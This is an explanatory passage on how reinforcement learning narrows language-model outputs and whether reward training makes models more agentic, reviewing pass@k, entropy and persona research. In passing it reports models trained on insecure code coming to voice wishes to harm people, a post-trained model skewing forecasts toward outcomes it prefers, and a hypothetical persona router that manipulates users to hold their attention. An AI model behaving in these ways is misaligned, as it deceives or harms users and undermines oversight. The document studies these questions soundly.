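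The result is narrower than many later citations suggest. Both models in the comparison had already been fine-tuned, so it does not show how much variety that step had removed from the base model. In preliminary tests on general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in variety between the models, and they suspect that their measures suit short texts better than long ones. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs and finds that supervised fine-tuning and reward training affect the two differently, so a single figure for diversity can hide opposite changes.

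Kirk and colleagues also tried to reduce the narrowing by raising β to hold the model closer to the fine-tuned one, but both performance and diversity for a given post fell. As the example with three answers showed, the formula for the target allows diversity to fall in some cases as β rises through intermediate values. Another possibility is that training didn't reach its target.

### Which problems can a model still solve?

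When rewards are verifiable, researchers can measure narrowing with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. At k = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. At large k, it shows whether the model still has any workable approach to a problem, even a rare one.

Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of success over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem on 30% of attempts and a hard one on 1%, for an average of 15.5%. Training raises the rate on the easy problem to 90% and lowers it on the hard one to 0.01%, so the average nearly triples, to 45%. With 128 attempts, however, the base model is almost certain to solve the easy problem and has a 72% chance of solving the hard one, so its pass@128 is about 86%. The trained model is also almost certain to solve the easy problem but has only a 1.3%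 chance on the hard one, so its pass@128 is about 51%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters before and after GRPO training on two sets of mathematics problems. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. Two models known for strong results on a difficult competition started nearly 30% ahead of their base models but still fell behind at large k.

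A model given many attempts can reach a correct final answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The base and trained models each solved 25 of these problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. In programming, where lucky guesses seldom pass a full set of tests, the starting models, which were instruction-tuned, again overtook the trained ones given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' solutions were already reasonably probable under the base models, and they conclude that training made existing approaches more frequent without adding new ones.

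Pass@k can understate how much a model's range of solution strategies has narrowed. A model can lose four of its five methods for a problem without a drop in pass@k if the fifth still works. Pass@k falls when the model stops finding any working method within k attempts.

Two replies from 2026 dispute how much of this narrowing reinforcement learning causes. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They then trained each copy with reinforcement learning alone, with supervised fine-tuning alone, and with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and it also raised pass@32. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised accuracy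 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning, rather than reinforcement learning, constrains exploration, perhaps because the model has already seen a worked solution to every training problem and is less likely to discover others.

Their own results qualify that conclusion. In the example they plot, fine-tuning raised pass@32 substantially before reinforcement learning lowered it slightly. From about 10 billion tokens onward, the direct route and the two-step route ended at about the same pass@8 and pass@32. The routes seem to differ more in which step produces the coverage than in how much coverage they reach. Fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per problem, instead of one, gave better pass@8 and pass@32 than reinforcement learning, so the number of demonstrated approaches matters more than whether demonstrations are used.

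The fine-tuning explanation also doesn't fit the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning without fine-tuning first, and still found lower coverage in the trained versions. Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, while many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues report occur at larger k. A model that solves 2% of grade-school problems also has much more room to improve than a 32-billion-parameter model that can solve most problems given enough attempts. Bansal and colleagues note that some runs from early copies failed to learn and that they report only the others. They also note that their findings have yet to be tested at the scale of leading models.

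Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, attribute the narrowing to the sparseness of right-or-wrong rewards. On one competition problem, a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 3.9% of samples. Training with a right-or-wrong reward raised the success rate to 10.2%, while training with partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Some of the solutions from the partial-credit training combined steps differently from the reference solution. They argue that reinforcement learning can therefore teach behavior that a base model practically lacks.

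The experiment shows how much a better reward helps, but it hardly refutes Yue and colleagues. The base model succeeds 3.9% of the time, which gives it a 99% chance of solving the problem within 128 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' measure it could already solve the problem. Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model to avoid the correct answer. Its success rate started at zero and stayed there under both rewards, although with partial credit it learned many of the intermediate steps. The partial credit also depended on a scoring scheme built for a single problem, which would be hard to provide for thousands.

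### Why training can overshoot its target

The penalized target can't account for a fall in pass@k under a right-or-wrong reward. One possible cause is the way gradient ascent updates a softmax model.

Take the earlier example of a wrong answer, A, and two correct answers, B and C, that each earn 1. The model has a score θ for each answer, and A, B and C also stand here for the probabilities that softmax computes from the scores. The expected reward is J = B + C. Raising the score of an answer increases J in proportion to two things: how often the model gives that answer, and how far the answer's reward is above average. For the two correct answers,

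∂J/∂θ_B = B(1 − J)  and  ∂J/∂θ_C = C(1 − J)

Gradient ascent changes each score at a rate equal to its derivative. Under softmax, log(B/C) is θ_B − θ_C, so subtracting one rate from the other gives

d/dt log(B/C) = (B − C)(1 − J)

With B = 0.3, C = 0.1 and J = 0.4, the rate is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. It is positive, so B becomes even more likely relative to C, although both earn the same reward. The model samples B three times as often, so B's score gets three times as much reinforcement.

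The equations also give the whole path. Dividing the two rates gives dθ_B/dθ_C = B/C, which implies that exp(−θ_C) − exp(−θ_B) never changes. The sum of the three scores stays constant too. Together these two facts determine B and C at every level of accuracy:

| Expected reward J | B | C | B to C | C if the odds had stayed at 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 3 to 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 to 1 | 0.23 |
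| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 24 to 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.986 | 0.013 | 74 to 1 | 0.25 |

C's probability first rises to about 0.12 and then declines, though C always earns the full reward. If training continued forever, it would fall to zero. This decline results from the path gradient ascent takes, and the objective doesn't require it. A natural gradient, which measures a step's size by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the scores change, would raise both scores equally and keep the odds at 3 to 1.

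Dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, speeds up the process without changing the path, at least when groups are large. A KL penalty counteracts the drift toward B, but only weakly at the usual strengths. In the row for J = 0.99, the drift has a rate of about 0.009, while a penalty with β = 0.001 pulls back toward the reference odds at about 0.0002. The drift shrinks as accuracy approaches 1, but the penalty's pull doesn't. The penalty would therefore eventually restore the reference odds, but trainers will usually have stopped before then.

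This also helps to explain the experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues in which a model had to name either 1 or 2 and earned the same reward for both. As long as the model makes some formatting errors, J is below 1 and whichever number is more likely pulls further ahead. The starting model favored 1, so most runs ended there. But a few lucky draws of 2 early in training could put 2 ahead, and the same process would then widen its lead.

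A real network uses the same parameters for many prompts rather than keeping a separate score for each answer, so a method that becomes more common on the training problems is likely to become more common on other problems too. If training replaces case-by-case checking with algebra wherever both work, the model may also stop trying case-by-case checking on problems where algebra fails. That would explain a loss of pass@k on new problems, although neither the calculation nor the pass@k studies shows that this happens.

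Entropy can fall even when the reward carries no information. Clay and colleagues trained a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3, an open model, with random rewards. Every answer then has the same expected reward, so with a KL penalty the target is the reference model. When they trained on 100 mathematics prompts, entropy still fell slightly, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 86% to about 32%. When they trained on 10,000 varied prompts, entropy rose and the model's abilities deteriorated broadly. Clay and colleagues suggest that likely answers are rewarded by chance more often because they are sampled more often. But likely answers also get below-average rewards more often, and the two effects cancel on average. The narrowing on 100 prompts therefore probably depends on accumulated sampling noise or on details of the update rule.

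### Entropy collapse

Entropy measures narrowing at the level of tokens, and trainers can follow it during a run. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did so for eleven open models from four families and three reinforcement learning algorithms, with no KL penalty, in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Entropy dropped steeply at the start and then went on falling toward zero. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training run, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The relation between performance R and entropy H followed a simple curve:

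R = −a · exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. On this curve, performance can never exceed b − a, the value at zero entropy. Cui and colleagues infer that models pay for performance with entropy and stop improving when none is left. The formula is a fit to runs in which nobody intervened to preserve entropy, so it describes how those runs went and doesn't prove that improvement must always use up entropy.

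Cui and colleagues also derive why entropy falls. To a first approximation, its rate of change is minus the covariance between how likely a token already is and how much training raises its score. With ordinary policy gradients, that rise depends on the token's advantage, so entropy falls when likely tokens do better than average and rises when they do worse. Both happen in the example with three answers. The wrong answer A is the most likely at the start, and entropy climbs from 0.90 to about 0.98 as training takes probability from A. Once B becomes the most likely, entropy falls, reaching 0.22 when accuracy is 99%. In their models, the covariance was positive for most of the run, as one would expect if the most likely tokens were usually good ones.

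*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also finds that tokens with positive advantages are the main drivers of entropy collapse. It identifies three settings that affect how entropy changes: the limit on the size of each update, the reuse of samples from earlier versions of the model, and the variety of the training data. Models whose entropy had collapsed further were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less closely.

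The same decline occurs in models that use tools. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, by which point it had stopped exploring. These values are equivalent to choosing among about 1.2 and 1.07 equally likely tokens per position. The agent already had few likely alternatives at the start, and most tokens in any text are almost fully determined by context. A small drop in average entropy can therefore reflect either a large loss at the few positions where different approaches diverge or just more uniform phrasing, and token entropy alone doesn't show which.

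### Raters who prefer typical text

When the reward comes from human feedback, it can itself favor narrow output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes much of the lost variety in chat models to typicality bias, human raters' systematic preference for familiar text over unusual text. A reward model trained on their choices would learn this preference too.

The formula for the target shows how much damage a small bias could do. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model, which serves here as a measure of how familiar the text is. Substituting this into the formula gives a target proportional to

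reference(x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(quality(x)/β)

If two equally good answers have odds of 3 to 1 under the reference model, then with α = 0.1 and β = 0.1 the exponent is 2 and the odds become 9 to 1. With β = 0.01, the exponent is 11 and the odds are about 177,000 to 1. This bias narrows the target itself, so even perfect optimization would produce a narrow model. It can affect wording, content and strategy, since people may find familiar plans as comfortable as familiar phrases.

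Mathematical answers are checked automatically, without raters, so typicality bias can't explain the pass@k results or the entropy collapse in reasoning models. It could explain much of the narrowing in chat models. For those, the *Guide* recommends asking for several answers with a probability for each, then drawing one of them. Such a prompt can help, which suggests, as the Python prompt for text-davinci-002 did, that some of the missing variety is still in the model. *Generative AI mode collapse* suggests that developers tolerate the loss because each single answer looks better after training, and the sameness is visible only across many answers.

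### Less forgetting with less variety

Although reinforcement learning narrows a model, experiments suggest that it causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this is because, of the many ways to perform a new task, reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. Bansal and colleagues saw a similar difference on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics, where fine-tuning lowered scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average and direct reinforcement learning barely lowered them.

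*Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on text that the model writes as it trains. REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms, resisted forgetting as well as GRPO did, so GRPO's refinements aren't responsible. Supervised fine-tuning on samples the model wrote before training still caused severe forgetting, but it caused much less when fresh samples were collected at the start of every pass through the data.

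Forgetting and diversity are measured differently. Researchers measure forgetting by testing whether the model can still do other tasks, and diversity by giving it one task repeatedly and comparing the answers. A model can therefore keep all its knowledge of history and law while its mathematical solutions become uniform.

A model can lose most of its variety while its KL divergence from the reference model stays small. Suppose the reference model divides its answers evenly among ten types, and training leaves only one type, with the relative probabilities of the answers within it unchanged. The reverse KL from the trained model to the reference is ln 10, or about 2.3, for the entire answer, whatever its length. Suppose instead that fine-tuning on another author's text preserves all ten types but shifts the style enough to add a divergence of 0.05 at every token. Over 500 tokens, the total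 is 25. By this measure, the model that lost nine of its ten answer types has moved about a tenth as far as the one that changed its style.

Sampling from the current model contributes to both results. Updates act mainly on texts the model already produces, so they seldom force it to write in an unfamiliar way, and most of its other abilities stay intact. They also do little to restore correct answers that the model has almost stopped giving. Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed and varied set of solutions would protect those answers, but it would also pull the model toward someone else's text. The division between what the model keeps and what it loses isn't exact, since Kirk and colleagues also found some loss of variety across different inputs.

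Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, measured both directions of KL during reward training. They continued training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from its best checkpoint, which also served as the reference model, and varied the penalty strength β. As β rose to 0.1, the reverse KL to the reference shrank sharply, but the forward KL fell much more slowly. Accuracy on competition problems outside the training set still declined after a brief improvement, while the training reward kept rising. Only β = 1 prevented the decline, but it also prevented any improvement.

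Huang and colleagues blame the narrowing on the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL. But their main runs used the GRPO version of the penalty, and Tang and Munos showed that, for a single draw, its gradient is that of the forward KL. Huang and colleagues also tried an estimator that does give the reverse KL gradient, and the outcome was the same. The direction of the penalty therefore seems to have mattered less than how weak it was relative to the reward. Either way, a model that stays close to its reference in reverse KL may still have lost many of the reference's solutions.

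## Why might concentration on high-reward behavior make a model more agentic?

A model that gives nearly the same answer every time might be steering toward something, or it might only have a habit. In late 2022, several AI safety researchers argued for steering. They held that reward training turns a predictor of text into an agent whose world is made of text. Their argument has four premises:

1. A base model reports how probable each continuation is, and it has no stake in which one follows.
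2. Reward training makes the model's outputs into choices, which steer the text toward continuations that earn reward.
3. Steering removes variation that affects the reward.
4. A system that steers toward the same kind of outcome across many situations is an agent.

If all four hold, reward training makes a model more agentic, and narrowing is a by-product. In this argument steering causes narrowing, but narrowing can also have other causes, such as raters' preference for familiar text. An observer who sees only the narrowing can't infer steering without ruling those out.

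### Why a predictor has no stake

In pre-training, the corpus fixes every token in advance. If the model predicts the wrong fifth word, the sixth word still follows the corpus's fifth word. A prediction therefore can't change the text that comes next, so training can't reward the model for making that text easier to predict or more pleasant. In reward training, the model's fifth word becomes part of the text, and the later words and the reward can depend on it.

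The likelihood loss also corrects any bias toward a favored continuation. Suppose a story describes the toss of a fair coin, and the model gives heads a probability of 0.9 because heads leads to a plot it favors. Its average loss on such tosses is ½ ln(1/0.9) + ½ ln(1/0.1) ≈ 1.20, compared with 0.69 for an even forecast. The gradient of this average loss with respect to the score for heads is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so each update lowers that score until the forecast is even.

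Some safety researchers describe a well-calibrated predictor as "goal agnostic", meaning that it can be said to maximize the accuracy of its forecasts but has no preference about the events it forecasts. On this view, any goal that affected the model's output would cause errors in its probabilities, which training would penalize. Proponents infer that a predictor should also be easier to inspect, since training gives it no reason to disguise its internal workings. They make an exception for a model that could manipulate its own training.

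However, pre-training penalizes biased forecasts only on text that resembles the corpus, not on unusual prompts. A predictor without goals can also write text that furthers someone's goals. Critics of the argument pointed out that base models train on web text written by people pursuing goals. To continue a negotiator's emails accurately, a model must write sentences that would further the negotiator's aims. *faq what the heck is goal agnosticism*, a fuller statement of the idea, calls misuse of a strong goal-agnostic system an extreme concern, and a critical comment on it adds the risk of accidentally losing control.

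### When outputs become choices

The formula for the penalized target gives "steering" one exact meaning. Tokens that tend to lead to well-rewarded text become more likely, and other tokens become less likely, so the model's next token depends on the reward that is likely to follow.

But on the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues, the same target is also a prediction. An agent that chooses words for their results would produce the same distribution as a predictor that has learned that the text ends well. The researchers who favored the agent description conceded that there is no sharp line between prediction and action, but defended their description as more useful. The two descriptions imply different behavior on prompts unlike those in training, and the formula doesn't determine which behavior will occur.

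One critic drew a related distinction between what training optimizes a model for and what the model itself optimizes. Developers know the training objective exactly, which is likelihood for a base model and reward for a reward-trained one. They don't know what either kind of model itself optimizes. A network that scores well on reward may represent the reward internally and select words to increase it, or it may have many habits that happened to score well.

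A coin-toss experiment offers some direct evidence that post-training can make a model's forecasts favor particular outcomes. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) wrote prompts in which a user promises to assign one of two tasks depending on a coin toss. In one example, heads meant a probability question about dice and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The prompt ended partway through the user's message, just before the result. Anthropic's assistant model Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Marks and colleagues repeated the test with 50 prompts that paired five tasks the model prefers with five it disprefers, swapping which side of the coin went with which task. The post-trained model systematically favored the toss that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically gave each side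 about 50%.

The correct forecast for a fair coin is known, so a goal-agnostic predictor shouldn't make this kind of error. The error also occurs in the user's turn, which post-training had not taught the model to write. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The network may have acquired preferences of its own, or it may have learned to expect stories in which events turn out as the assistant prefers. The assistant's traits may also have carried over into the model's other text. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it can't show how much of the bias came from reward.

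That limitation applies to much of the evidence in the 2022 debate. The most discussed example, text-davinci-002, turned out not to have been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Critics replied that almost all the cited changes already appear with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on demonstrations is still prediction, only of demonstrators instead of web authors, and it is hard to see why predicting demonstrators should create an agent if predicting web authors doesn't. Some defenders accepted the point about existing models but expected reinforcement learning to have larger effects as developers used more of it.

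Critics did grant that, unlike imitation, reward training can reinforce any action that scores well, including a creative and harmful one that nobody demonstrated. A model that imitates demonstrators has no reason to deliberately produce an action that none of them would take.

### What steering should remove

If a model steers toward reward, its outputs should become alike in whatever affects the reward. Nothing requires them to become alike in other respects. For the penalized target G, this takes an exact form. Write λ for 1/β, so that a larger λ means a weaker penalty. Then

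d(average reward)/dλ = variance of the reward under G

The average reward rises quickly while outputs still differ in reward and stops rising once they all earn the same reward. In the earlier example with one wrong answer and two equally rewarded right ones, the variance of the reward is about 0.23 at β = 1 and almost zero at β = 0.1, but the output still varies between the two right answers.

Such convergence is more informative when it occurs from a wider range of starting points. Proponents of the agent description cited a model that would suddenly turn its text into an invitation to a wedding party. They read this as an agent using any available means to reach rewarding text. A rival reading from the same period holds that the model is still a predictor, and that further training changes which world the model predicts text about. In a world where nearly all text is pleasant, a text that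 starts unpleasantly will probably turn pleasant soon, and a wedding is one way for that to happen. Under this reading, the model returns to cheerful text because that is the likely continuation, just as a base model returns to ordinary English after a misprint.

### Predicting and acting

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed attempt to connect narrowing with planning. It compares two families of open models, Llama 2 and OLMo, with assistants that developers made from them using human feedback. It calls the base models "world models", because they estimate what comes next in arbitrary documents, and the assistants "agent models". The largest had 70 billion parameters, and all are now several generations old.

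The assistants had become worse at predicting text than their base models. Li and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, on nine collections ranging from Wikipedia to chat transcripts. The assistants did worse even on chat and instruction data, the text closest to their training. They still did worse after both versions were fine-tuned on each collection.

A model can have a high perplexity just because it is overconfident, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the assistants still ranked words correctly. They counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the true final word of a story passage. With post-training, the average rose from 7.6 to 10.0 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 6.2 to 8.6 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Sharpening a distribution doesn't change the order of the words, so post-training must have done more than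 sharpen it.

The assistants' confidence also depended on who had written the text so far. When they continued their own text, they gave their most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. On human text they remained unsure, giving a non-negligible probability to slightly more tokens than the base models did.

Li and colleagues then drew 100 answers to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling settings until both kinds of model used a similar proportion of distinct word sequences, so that a general difference in variety wouldn't explain the results. The assistants' answers still overlapped far more. On average, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the assistant's answers, and a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, about the length of a sentence.

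Li and colleagues aligned the 100 answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences, to see where the shared passages fell. They looked for "anchor spans", passages of at least 30 characters that appear at the same aligned position in at least 20% of the answers. When they asked an assistant for the differences between Python and JavaScript, nearly all its answers contained several long anchor spans in the same order, with varied text in between. The base model's answers had no such shared structure. The assistant's answers overlapped most near the beginning and the end.

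Li and colleagues interpret the skeleton as an implicit blueprint for the answer. To support this, they trained linear probes, which are simple models that extract information from a network's internal activity. The probes used activity from the 28th of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers to predict the tokens one, two and three places after the next one. They were more accurate when the assistant was writing its own text than when the base model was writing its own.

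This result is weaker than it looks because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, predictable text is easier for any probe to predict. They also found that the base model's activity predicted the assistant's text better than the assistant's activity predicted the base model's text, so at least part of the advantage seems to come from the text. Three tokens is also a short distance in an answer of several hundred. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained similar probes on ordinary text and found that their accuracy declined steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, it was indistinguishable from guessing by word frequency in all three models tested.

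### Does planning require predictability?

The theoretical part of *Predicting vs. Acting* argues that the trade-off is fundamental for any model of limited capacity. It starts from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation s in reinforcement learning:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

R is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, P is its probability given the action, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. If P is the same whatever the agent does, planning is useless because the agent can't influence what happens next. An agent that can choose its next situation with certainty does at least as well as one that faces the same options with some randomness added.

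When a language model samples a token, that token is always added to the text, so the uncertainty comes from the model's own later sampling rather than from the environment. For example, an answer that opens by promising three reasons succeeds only if the later tokens give three reasons. If each token had a 1% chance of irreparably ruining an answer, only about 0.7% of 500-token answers would avoid such an error. At a 0.01% chance per token, about 95% would. Li and colleagues conclude that an agent must make its future actions largely predictable to itself, whereas a world model must preserve the real uncertainty of human text.

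The arithmetic supports a connection between competence and low uncertainty at the tokens where an error would be fatal, but it doesn't explain why the assistants repeat whole sentences. A writer with a plan needs to know that three reasons will follow, but not how they will be worded. Anchor spans are more uniform than a plan requires, and a model with a memorized template for each type of question would produce them too. Li and colleagues also suggest a less ambitious explanation, that training settles on phrases that have already earned high rewards, since exploring others is risky. That would explain the repetition even if the model did no planning as it wrote.

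A human plan also includes responses to events. If the person asking about programming languages interrupts to say they only write software for phones, a planner should drop most of the skeleton and keep the purpose. Li and colleagues sampled complete answers to fixed prompts, so they measured how consistent the answers were across samples.

### Later measurements

Ari Holtzman, who co-wrote *Predicting vs. Acting*, returned to the subject a year later with more models in *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025). The paper measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of the average entropy per token. It can be read as the number of equally likely next tokens that would give the same uncertainty. Post-training generally reduced it by a factor of two to five, and sometimes from about 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. The concentration that Li and colleagues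 reported in *Predicting vs. Acting* therefore reappears in later models, including the Llama 3 family.

The follow-up is less favorable to the idea that the concentration comes from becoming an agent. The branching factor also falls over the course of a text in base models, even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then declined again as the model continued writing, in both base models and assistants. This decline is thus partly a general feature of models that condition on what they have already written. Post-training lowers the branching factor and makes its early decline steeper.

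Yang and colleagues also measured models released at successive stages of training. In one series, the branching factor on a story-writing task fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning. Training on human preferences lowered it only to about 2.17, whether by reinforcement learning or by direct preference optimization, which fits the model to comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. In OLMo 2, the larger drop came from supervised fine-tuning in the 7-billion-parameter model and from preference training in the 13-billion-parameter one. These figures broadly support the critics' claim that much of the change comes before any reward, although how much depends on the model and how it was trained.

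Another experiment suggests that base models already contain low-entropy paths. Yang and colleagues had the base model Llama-3-70B generate text, but took a single word from a much smaller assistant model whenever the base model's top choice had a low probability. Most of these substitutions came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped. An opening in the assistant's style, such as "Sure", seems to be enough to put a base model on a low-entropy path. If so, post-training may mainly change which path the model starts on.

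Yang and colleagues interpret low entropy late in an answer as commitment to a line of reasoning. They cut off a model's answers after 25 or 200 tokens, sampled new continuations, and reported that accuracy dropped sharply, especially after the 200-token cut. But a new continuation sampled from the same model with the same settings has the same distribution as the original, so average accuracy shouldn't change unless something else in the procedure differed. The drop is therefore doubtful evidence of commitment.

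They also gave models a task, a partial plan, and a message reporting that an event had invalidated part of the plan. The branching factor at the next step was higher than after a message reporting normal progress, but the increase was smaller in more heavily trained assistants. The smaller increase could mean that these assistants replanned quickly and confidently, or that they failed to account for the event. Entropy doesn't distinguish these possibilities, because they differ in what the model does next.

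Experiments that intervene on a model's internal activity give better evidence of planning than probes do. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) say that a model plans for a later word if an internal feature already represents that word and suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later word. In one programming task, Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, had to sort pairs by their second element, which in code has the index 1. A feature promoting "1" was already active at the word "sorted". When the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket early, and the program failed its tests.

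Nainani and colleagues found planning of this kind in both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma. The base version planned less effectively, and they conclude that tuning refined an existing ability. On a rhyming couplet, the tuned version showed no planning by their criteria and apparently settled on its rhyme only when it reached the last word. Earlier research, however, had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model, chose rhymes in advance.

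Planning in a base model is consistent with the premise that it has no stake in the text. Pre-training can't reward a model for changing later words, but it does reward internal calculations that help predict them. A person who writes "sorted" followed by a comma usually has the rest of the line in mind, so a good predictor of that person needs to represent the rest of the line too. Planning a few words ahead is therefore weak evidence that reward has made a model agentic.

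### Selection for authors who succeed

Training could also make a model more agentic by changing which personas it adopts. Because its training text comes from many different authors, a language model can write as many personas, meaning characters or types of author. Some personas pursue goals competently and others don't. If training favors successful text, it should favor the personas that tend to produce it.

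An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a base model writes as a "solver" with probability 0.1 and as a "casual writer" with probability 0.9. The solver succeeds at a typical task 80% of the time and the casual writer 5% of the time. The probability that the solver writes the text and succeeds is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and for the casual writer it is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Given one success, the probability that the solver wrote it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. Each further success by the same persona multiplies the odds in the solver's favor by 0.8/0.05 = 16.

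| Tasks that the same persona must complete | Probability of the solver | Chance of success on another task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 64% | 53% |
| 2 | 96.6% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 80% |

The calculation assumes that personas are fixed, so selection changes only their shares and not their abilities. The last column therefore can't exceed 80%. The calculation also assumes that, once the persona is known, success on one task is independent of success on another. If the tasks were near-copies, a casual writer who happened to know the first answer would know the others too, and the second and third successes would do little to change the shares.

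The table suggests that long tasks should select among personas more strongly than short tasks do. A quiz question requires only one success, while a programming assignment may require a dozen correct steps, usually all written by the same persona. Developers who reward only the completed assignment are in effect rewarding personas that succeed many times in a row.

How far real training moves toward the solver depends on what it can change. If a flexible model reached the penalized target for a single task with a right-or-wrong reward and a very low β, it would produce only correct answers, 64% of them in the solver's manner and 36% in the casual writer's. Suppose instead that training can change only the mixture of personas, and that their texts are easy to tell apart. The solver earns 0.75 more on average, so the best odds of solver to casual writer are

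(0.1/0.9) · exp(0.75/β)

At β = 0.1 this gives odds of about 200 to 1 in favor of the solver, or 99.5%. With the same reward and base model, much of the casual writer's manner survives when training can correct individual answers, but almost none survives when it can only select authors.

Selection depends only on success, however, not on goals. A third persona, a "template writer", might fill in a memorized form without regard to the result and also succeed 80% of the time on the training tasks. If the solver and the template writer each have a prior probability of 0.1, each has a probability of almost exactly 50% after three successes. Only tasks on which the template fails would make the solver more probable than the template writer. Choosing among personas therefore makes a model more agentic only if the successful personas succeeded because they pursued goals. That is plausible when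 the tasks are long and varied, but much less so when one form of answer fits them all.

### Where the agency would lie

Marks and colleagues propose that a network learns to simulate many personas during pre-training, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. On their account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer.

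The account explains some otherwise puzzling results. Models trained to insert security flaws into code without being asked can go on to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Training on the same code doesn't have this effect if the user's prompt explicitly requests the flaws. The request makes the code look like the work of an obliging author rather than a malicious one. These results support an assumption behind the mixture example, that training on one kind of task can change the persona a model uses for others.

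Marks and colleagues then ask whether the Assistant is the "locus of agency". By agency they mean roughly having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting so as to bring about the preferred states. They set out a range of views:

- On the "operating system" view, the network remains something close to a neutral simulator. All goal pursuit belongs to the simulated characters, much as the laws of physics have no aims of their own although people do.
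- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien monster, the network itself has goals and plays the Assistant as a mask that it could drop.
- On the "router" view, post-training adds a simple mechanism for choosing personas, and that mechanism may serve a goal that none of them has. A model trained to keep users engaged could switch among characters until one held the user's attention, even if no character cared about engagement.

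If the network is still a simulator, the narrowing reflects greater certainty about which character is speaking, and the network hasn't become an agent in its own right. The system may still pursue goals, because the character does. Its wording could also stay as varied as the character's, since a single resourceful author can write the same request in many ways. If the network or a router steers the system, knowing the Assistant's character wouldn't be enough to predict what the system does.

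Marks and colleagues don't claim to know which view is right. Outside the format of a conversation, post-trained models mostly write as base models do. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversational markers, it continued the text as a fragment of a data file. This is evidence against the network having strong goals of its own, because such goals should also show up outside conversations. But the coin-toss result is evidence against the network being a pure predictor. Earlier interpretability research also found that a small share of features, under 1% in one case, exist only after post-training.

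Reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behavior without personas. Networks that start from random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without imitating human games. Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect language models to differ. Post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has, and using its existing ability to simulate people with goals is an easy way to fit the training data. They expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not notice the persona account becoming a worse guide to behavior that year, though they think it plausible that it could become much less useful.

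## Can a model be narrow without a goal, or pursue a goal without being narrow?

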